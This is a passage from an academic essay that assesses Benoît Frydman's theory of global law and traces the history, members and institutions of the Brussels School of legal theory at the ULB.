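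Frydman's claim that benchmarks tend to replace rules also goes further than his team's studies. In Lewkowicz's account, indicators reinforce labour standards and promises that courts can enforce. Bank stress tests operate within national and European legislation. These cases suggest that indicators often work alongside rules. Frydman's 2022 text gives no example of a benchmark replacing a rule.

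He mentions artificial intelligence there only in passing. He writes that reconstructing how jurists of the past interpreted texts in practice would be extremely ambitious, perhaps impossible, even with "what is called 'artificial intelligence'". He published this before language models came into general use, and the size of the legal record is a much smaller obstacle now.

### Rival theories

Frydman's main complaint about other accounts of global law is that they apply an old theory to a new object. In a 2015 lecture in Paris, he compared them to ready-to-wear clothes and said they could produce only limited knowledge.

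The school closest to his own work is Global Administrative Law, which is associated with New York University. Its members study many of the same bodies, including ISO and the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervision. They look for signs that these bodies have adopted principles of good administration, such as transparency and a fair hearing. According to Chérot, the Brussels group thinks this school still depends on Hart's idea of law, in which "secondary" rules determine how people may make and change the "primary" rules of conduct. Researchers who look for proper procedures may overlook equally important norms that arose without them. The warning is fair, but procedures do sometimes matter. Bricteux herself found that a large body of safeguards, modelled on the rule of law, had developed around the companies that manage domain names.

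In *Intimations of Global Law* (2015), Neil Walker sees global law in structures that claim to apply across the planet without depending on the consent of states. According to Chérot, Walker thinks global law is partly a projection of what law should become, but must claim to be law already, or it would be only an aspiration or a forecast. The Brussels group finds this reminiscent of natural law, because Walker still measures new norms against general features that law is supposed to have.

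Frydman takes more interest in the German sociologist of law Gunther Teubner. Teubner sees world society as breaking up into specialised fields such as finance and science, each with its own logic, leaving law to manage the collisions between them. Frydman objects that Teubner still recognises law only where rules belong to a separate order that claims authority. With a broader idea of law, one could also find it inside the specialised fields.

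The complaint about ready-to-wear theories applies to some extent to Frydman too. Holmes wrote about the bad man in 1897, and by Frydman's own account the four premises come from earlier generations of pragmatists. Frydman can reply that he studied the cases first and recognised the tradition only later. That makes it less likely that he forced the cases to fit the tradition, although his training had already taught him what to look for.

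### The view from international law

Frydman calls global law a polemical concept aimed at public international law, the law that states make with one another. On the traditional view, the only subjects of public international law are states and the organisations they create, and all of it rests on state sovereignty.

Ascensio's paper partly supports Frydman. International courts and monitoring bodies now use non-binding guidelines when they interpret treaties, to make the treaties more effective. In 2014, for example, the International Court of Justice took the International Whaling Commission's guidelines into account in a dispute between Australia and Japan, after stressing that the guidelines were not binding.

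But Ascensio also describes governments taking back control over what their treaties mean. Members of the World Trade Organization can adopt official interpretations of its agreements. The North American Free Trade Agreement and the trade agreement between Canada and the European Union gave intergovernmental commissions a similar power. Ascensio thinks governments are trying to rebalance power between themselves and international courts through these measures, although judges still have to interpret the official interpretations.

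Frydman's account allows for some of this, since he says that the ability to escape a state's jurisdiction does not necessarily mean the state is in irreversible decline. Yet he regularly describes the global environment as "non-sovereign", a word that suits the domain name system much better than trade law, where governments are acting together to restrain judges.

In a passage that Frydman quotes, Ascensio suggests observing social norms of every type, whoever produces them, and seeing how they influence behaviour and legal reasoning. He finds this hard to do for now except through case studies. Frydman agrees completely with this approach, but wonders whether even open-minded international lawyers are ready to include indicators and algorithms.

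### Is every effective norm law?

If lawyers should study everything that effectively regulates conduct, their subject becomes very broad and includes even prices and speed bumps. Frydman's approach therefore raises the question of what, if anything, makes a norm a legal one.

Frydman deliberately postpones defining law. In his view, conflicts between rival visions and practices determine what counts as law, so a theorist cannot fix it in advance. He adds that in pragmatic research a definition comes towards the end, when the researcher has worked out what the object is. His immediate concern is that lawyers will ignore standards and rankings if they cannot call them legal, and so miss some of the most important institutions of their time. He cites Jeremy Bentham, who studied "indirect legislation" and wanted to bring norms of every kind into a single field. Chérot, a sympathetic reader,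 notes that Frydman leaves open how to recognise law among the facts.

These are good reasons for lawyers to study rankings, but not to call them law. Doctors study diet without classifying food as medicine. Whether something counts as law matters more when someone has to decide a case. The judges in the whaling dispute could use the guidelines while recognising that they did not bind Japan. They could not have drawn that distinction by asking only whether the guidelines were effective. A courier who loses work because of an algorithm also needs to know whether the platform has broken a legal duty or merely treated people badly.

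Frydman's own theory also requires him to say what law is. To show that global law is a new model of legal reasoning, he has to distinguish legal reasoning from management, especially if managers' tools are taking over the functions of rules. After some twenty years of case studies, he had not said what law is, though he had defined global law as a point of view on it.

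## What is the Brussels School, and who belongs to it?

People use the name "Brussels School" for three overlapping groups of scholars around the ULB: the reformers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the jurists who worked with Perelman after the Second World War, and Frydman's present team. They share an interest in legal practice, but they have worked on very different subjects and sometimes disagreed about philosophy.

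The age of the name is uncertain. In early 2013 the Perelman Centre organised a lecture series on the School, and its announcement, which Juris Diversitas published, dated the name to the 1960s. In 2022 Frydman dated it to the end of the nineteenth century. His team had spent much of the time in between studying the School's history, so they probably discovered the earlier origin then.

### The reformers and the internationalists

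According to Frydman, the School's first generation were positivists. Positivism usually means the nineteenth-century belief that scholars could study society with the methods of the natural sciences, which differs from Kelsen's legal positivism. Eugène Dupréel (1879–1967), Perelman's teacher, abandoned positivism for a pluralist and pragmatic philosophy. He saw society as a set of overlapping groups with their own, sometimes conflicting, values.

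As Goltzberg (2022) explains in *Dupréel et Perelman*, Dupréel argued in 1935 that true knowledge has two marks, usefulness and the power to bring all minds into agreement. He thought usefulness alone was not enough because errors can be useful too, such as a miscalculation that makes a bridge stronger. Perelman treated truth as only one value among others and was more interested in what an audience would accept. Goltzberg places both men close to pragmatism but adds in a footnote that they balked at the label, which Frydman uses for the whole School.

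Among the jurists, Paul Vander Eycken and Henri De Page took up "free scientific research", a European reform movement. Its supporters held that when a statute gives no answer, judges should look for one in the needs of society and stop pretending that the legislator had already given one. René Marcq introduced practical exercises for law students in 1920 and founded a critical law review. De Page's treatise on Belgian civil law, which he wrote with René Dekkers, became a standard work.

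Frydman has also added two internationalists to the family, Paul Otlet and Henri La Fontaine. La Fontaine studied law at the ULB and trained with the jurist Edmond Picard, who later took on Otlet as well, according to Blanquet (2010). Otlet and La Fontaine founded the International Federation for Documentation and the Union of International Associations, according to Rayward's *The Universe of Information* (1975). They also campaigned for a world law to meet the needs of a world society. Frydman wrote about them in a 2016 chapter with a subtitle describing global law as "a century-old idea".

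Otlet and La Fontaine are better forerunners of Frydman's subject than of his theory. They started from a world society and wanted a law to match it, whereas Frydman's definition of global law starts from a participant's point of view. Chérot finds the precedent valuable but acknowledges that the two periods differ.

### Perelman's generation

Abroad, "Brussels School" usually means the people around Perelman, Foriers and Walter Ganshof van der Meersch. In a definition that Chérot quotes, Frydman credits them with making the arguments used in court a subject for legal theory and with bringing general principles, fundamental rights and values back into the law in force.

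Ganshof's career shows how this worked in practice. He was the chief public prosecutor at Belgium's highest ordinary court, the Court of Cassation, where his office advised the judges on the law. In 1971 a cheese company was trying to recover import duties that Belgium had charged in breach of the European treaties. Parliament had passed a statute to stop such claims, and under the usual rule the later law would have prevailed. Ganshof argued that the treaty should take priority, and the court agreed. No Belgian constitutional text gave treaties priority, and the court relied instead on the nature of international treaty law, the kind of general argument that Perelman's group studied. Ganshof also founded the ULB's Institute of European Studies and sat on the European Court of Human Rights.

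The 2013 announcement gives a much broader list. It includes the criminal lawyer Robert Legros, who worked on the mental element of crimes, and Jacques Vanderlinden, a leading theorist of legal pluralism, who studied law on three continents. Jean Salmon, who took part in Perelman's seminars, brought the School's interest in argument into international law and combined it with close attention to the balance of power between states. The list also includes specialists in contracts, commercial law and public law, and begins to resemble a list of the ULB law faculty's most distinguished members.

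People did not have to share Perelman's philosophy to work with him. Frydman describes the Italian theorist Norberto Bobbio as a significant contributor to the School's collective work, although Bobbio was a leading normativist. This makes the School hard to define by a doctrine. It was closer to a shared way of working, which its members passed on through teaching and joint research.

### Frydman's collaborators

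Gregory Lewkowicz is the colleague most involved in running the current group. He works on global law, algorithms and the legal professions, and ran the Brussels bar's observatory when GTLS published his profile in 2018. FARI, a Brussels institute for artificial intelligence, lists him as its academic director for the ULB and as director of the Perelman Centre's Smart Law Hub. He and Frydman have written together on whether the theory of legal sources can accommodate global law. They also worked on the 2007 book on corporate responsibility and co-regulation with Ludovic Hennebel, Pierre-François Docquir and the philosopher Thomas Berns. Berns has studied the political history of statistics and, with Antoinette Rouvroy, developed the idea of "algorithmic governmentality", meaning government through automated profiling. Both subjects are close to Frydman's later work on governance by data.

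Isabelle Rorive has worked with Frydman for longer. They gave a joint paper in an Oxford seminar programme on 4 October 2001 (Frydman and Rorive 2001), so their postdoctoral project was probably under way by then. She now works mainly on discrimination. In her chapter of *Les défis du droit global*, which Chérot summarises, she argues that comparing legal systems can be strategic as well as descriptive. Lawyers who know which arguments have succeeded before one court can use them, or prepare to counter them, before another.

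Hennebel is a human rights lawyer. In a paper whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, he, Frydman and Lewkowicz compared how governments in the United States, Europe and China get private companies to police the internet, and examined how this affects the rule of law. In the 2018 collection, he asked whether the values behind human rights could be separated from the state. He thought global law was a good place to explore that question, but noted the objection that supposedly universal values can help some nations dominate others.

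Arnaud Van Waeyenberge, who edited the 2014 book on standards and indicators with Frydman, has studied carbon markets, in which companies buy and sell permits to emit greenhouse gases. He criticizes how these markets have performed but considers it unrealistic to abandon them suddenly, and looks for ways to improve them. Caroline Bricteux, the group's specialist in internet domain names, edited *Les défis du droit global* with Frydman. David Restrepo Amariles, who wrote its conclusion, describes law as a kind of engineering and wants lawyers to design new devices with tools from management, finance and computing as well as legal rules.

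Stefan Goltzberg differs somewhat from the rest of the school because he still works on Perelman's subject, legal reasoning. He has written a book on Perelman and translated the American theorist Frederick Schauer's introduction to legal reasoning into French. He is also one of Frydman's more persistent critics, as his defence of literal reading shows.

Among the younger researchers, Nathan Genicot works on law and artificial intelligence and on the history of science. He holds a doctorate in law, according to FARI's *Nathan Genicot*, and divides his time between the Perelman Centre and a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the city's Dutch-speaking university. Derave, Frydman and Genicot (2024) edited a collection for Larcier. Genicot also wrote a chapter on the "spectre" of social credit, the scoring of citizens by their behaviour. Alice Briegleb and Frydman published a chapter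 in October 2025 on compliance in global law, meaning companies' duty to organise themselves to prevent breaches of the rules.

Several of these people have also worked elsewhere. Hennebel moved to Aix-en-Provence, where he hosted Frydman's lecture in 2024. Restrepo Amariles and Van Waeyenberge have taught at HEC Paris, a French business school. All three still appear in the undated membership list of ULB's *Centre Perelman de philosophie du droit*, so the list is more reliable for who has belonged to the group than for who works in Brussels now.

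### A book series, an annual week and a society

The group publishes many of its books in "Penser le droit", the Bruylant series that Frydman directs and Lewkowicz has helped to run since 2006. The series includes the 2012 collection on legal science, the 2014 book on indicators and *Les défis du droit global*. This lets the team publish its work as a connected programme, but the series editors have often edited their own work, which makes outside reviews more important. Chérot reviewed the 2018 collection, as did Paul Auriel, then a doctoral student in Paris. The Global & Transnational Law Society called Auriel's review, published in *Jus Politicum*, "interesting" on its *News* page.

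The Brussels Global Law Week has done more to expose the group to disagreement. The first ran from 18 to 22 May 2015, after similar events in New York and London, and was open to students, campaigners, practising lawyers and regulators as well as academics, according to the Global & Transnational Law Society's *Brussels Global Law Week 2015* page. Each year's programme combined legal theory with practical problems in particular sectors. The organisers invited some of the theorists Frydman criticises. Neil Walker came to debate his book in 2017, and Gunther Teubner was scheduled to give the Chaïm Perelman Lecture in May 2019, according to Conflict of Laws' *The 2019 edition of the Brussels Global Week* (2019).

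Frydman and Lewkowicz also founded the Global and Transnational Law Society, with Karim Benyekhlef of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Levrat of the University of Geneva. The society's stated aim is to challenge the "conservative boundaries of State law" and to bring lawyers together with economists, anthropologists and specialists in information technology. In 2018 Lewkowicz was its executive director.

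### An inheritance claimed late

Frydman says he began his work on global law with no thought of continuing the Brussels School, whose history his group took up only in 2013. The announcement for the lectures that began that February already presented Perelman's disciples as extending the School's pragmatic approach to global law. By June, Frydman (2013), in *The Brussels School of Jurisprudence, Global Law and the Competition of Normativities*, was summarising some fifteen years of the Centre's research under the School's name. The group therefore claimed this continuity before doing most of the historical work that could test it. Frydman may still be right about the continuity, since he could have picked up the School's habits from his teachers without having a name for them. But lawyers in many places learn by studying cases, and his recollections alone cannot show that his way of studying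 them came from a distinct Brussels tradition.

Chérot noticed a more basic difficulty. Perelman and his colleagues studied how judges interpret the law within the ordinary institutions of a state, whereas Frydman's team studies norms that arise largely outside them. Chérot says the distance seems "considerable", though Frydman convinced him that the two projects belong together. Frydman starts from Perelman's view that one can determine a rule's meaning only in the context where it is applied. He treats this as one case of his broader principle that a rule's meaning lies in its effects, which also covers rankings and technical standards.

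Goltzberg offers some support from the philosophers' side. He thinks Dupréel and Perelman both helped make sense of newer types of norms and sources of law. Dupréel's theory of convention, for instance, covered all sorts of agreements, of which law was only the outstanding example.

Moving from context to effects is still a large step. Perelman wanted to know how a judge can justify a decision to people who might disagree with it. A credit rating can raise a government's borrowing costs without persuading that government of anything. Someone who studies only the rating's effects keeps Perelman's interest in practice but drops his question about good reasons. Rorive's work on discrimination cases is closer to Perelman's, because she also studies the arguments.

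Frydman reports a related complaint from Manuel Atienza, a Spanish specialist in legal argumentation, who reproached the Centre for not continuing Perelman's work on argumentation proper. Frydman does not think that would have been the best course. Dupréel had abandoned the positivism of his predecessors, and Perelman had gone beyond Dupréel. Frydman argues that each generation has to choose objects of study that suit the needs of its time, and he calls this a "categorical imperative" for a school that professes pragmatism. He doubts that analysing the arguments in judgments is the best way to detect the new norms of a global, digital society. He also believes that Perelman and his colleagues had got most of what mattered out of their method in almost forty years of intensive work. In his view, applying it to one new judgment after another risked sterile repetition, which is what became of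 medieval scholasticism after its creative beginnings.

This is a good defence of changing subjects, since Perelman did not simply repeat Dupréel, and nobody could reasonably expect Frydman to spend his career repeating Perelman. It is a weaker defence of the name, because if breaking with one's teachers counts as loyalty to the School, almost any new project at the ULB could qualify. Frydman needs something that stayed the same, and his best candidate is the habit of judging rules by what they do in practice. But he says that American legal realists and other movements shared that habit, so it does not distinguish a Brussels school. The group is set apart by its descent through teachers, students and a common institution. On that basis the name is fair, provided nobody takes it to mean that global law follows from the new rhetoric.

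Atienza's complaint also keeps some force. Although Goltzberg continues to work on argumentation, and Frydman and the philosopher Michel Meyer edited a book for the 2012 centenary of Perelman's birth, the Centre has worked mostly on other subjects. Argumentation was less exhausted than Frydman suggests. When an algorithm or a ranking is used to decide something important about people, they may well want to know what reasons would justify the result, and Perelman's theory was about such reasons.

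The historical research took far longer than the group expected and led to a two-volume boxed set from the ULB's press. *La naissance de l'École de Bruxelles* (Frydman, Audren and Genicot, 2022), published on 30 June 2022, covers the School's birth in 314 pages. Frydman and Lewkowicz edited the companion volume, *Le droit selon l'École de Bruxelles* ("Law according to the Brussels School"), which includes Goltzberg's chapter on the two philosophers. Frydman says the work taught him a great deal and confirmed his belief that he was carrying on the School's approach.

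Published reviews of either volume are hard to find, so it is too early to say how they have been received. Most of the main authors and editors belong to the group whose ancestry they discuss. The clearest exception is Audren, a research director at the French national research centre CNRS who works at the Sciences Po law school. He had already challenged Frydman's way of writing history in his criticisms of *Le sens des lois*.
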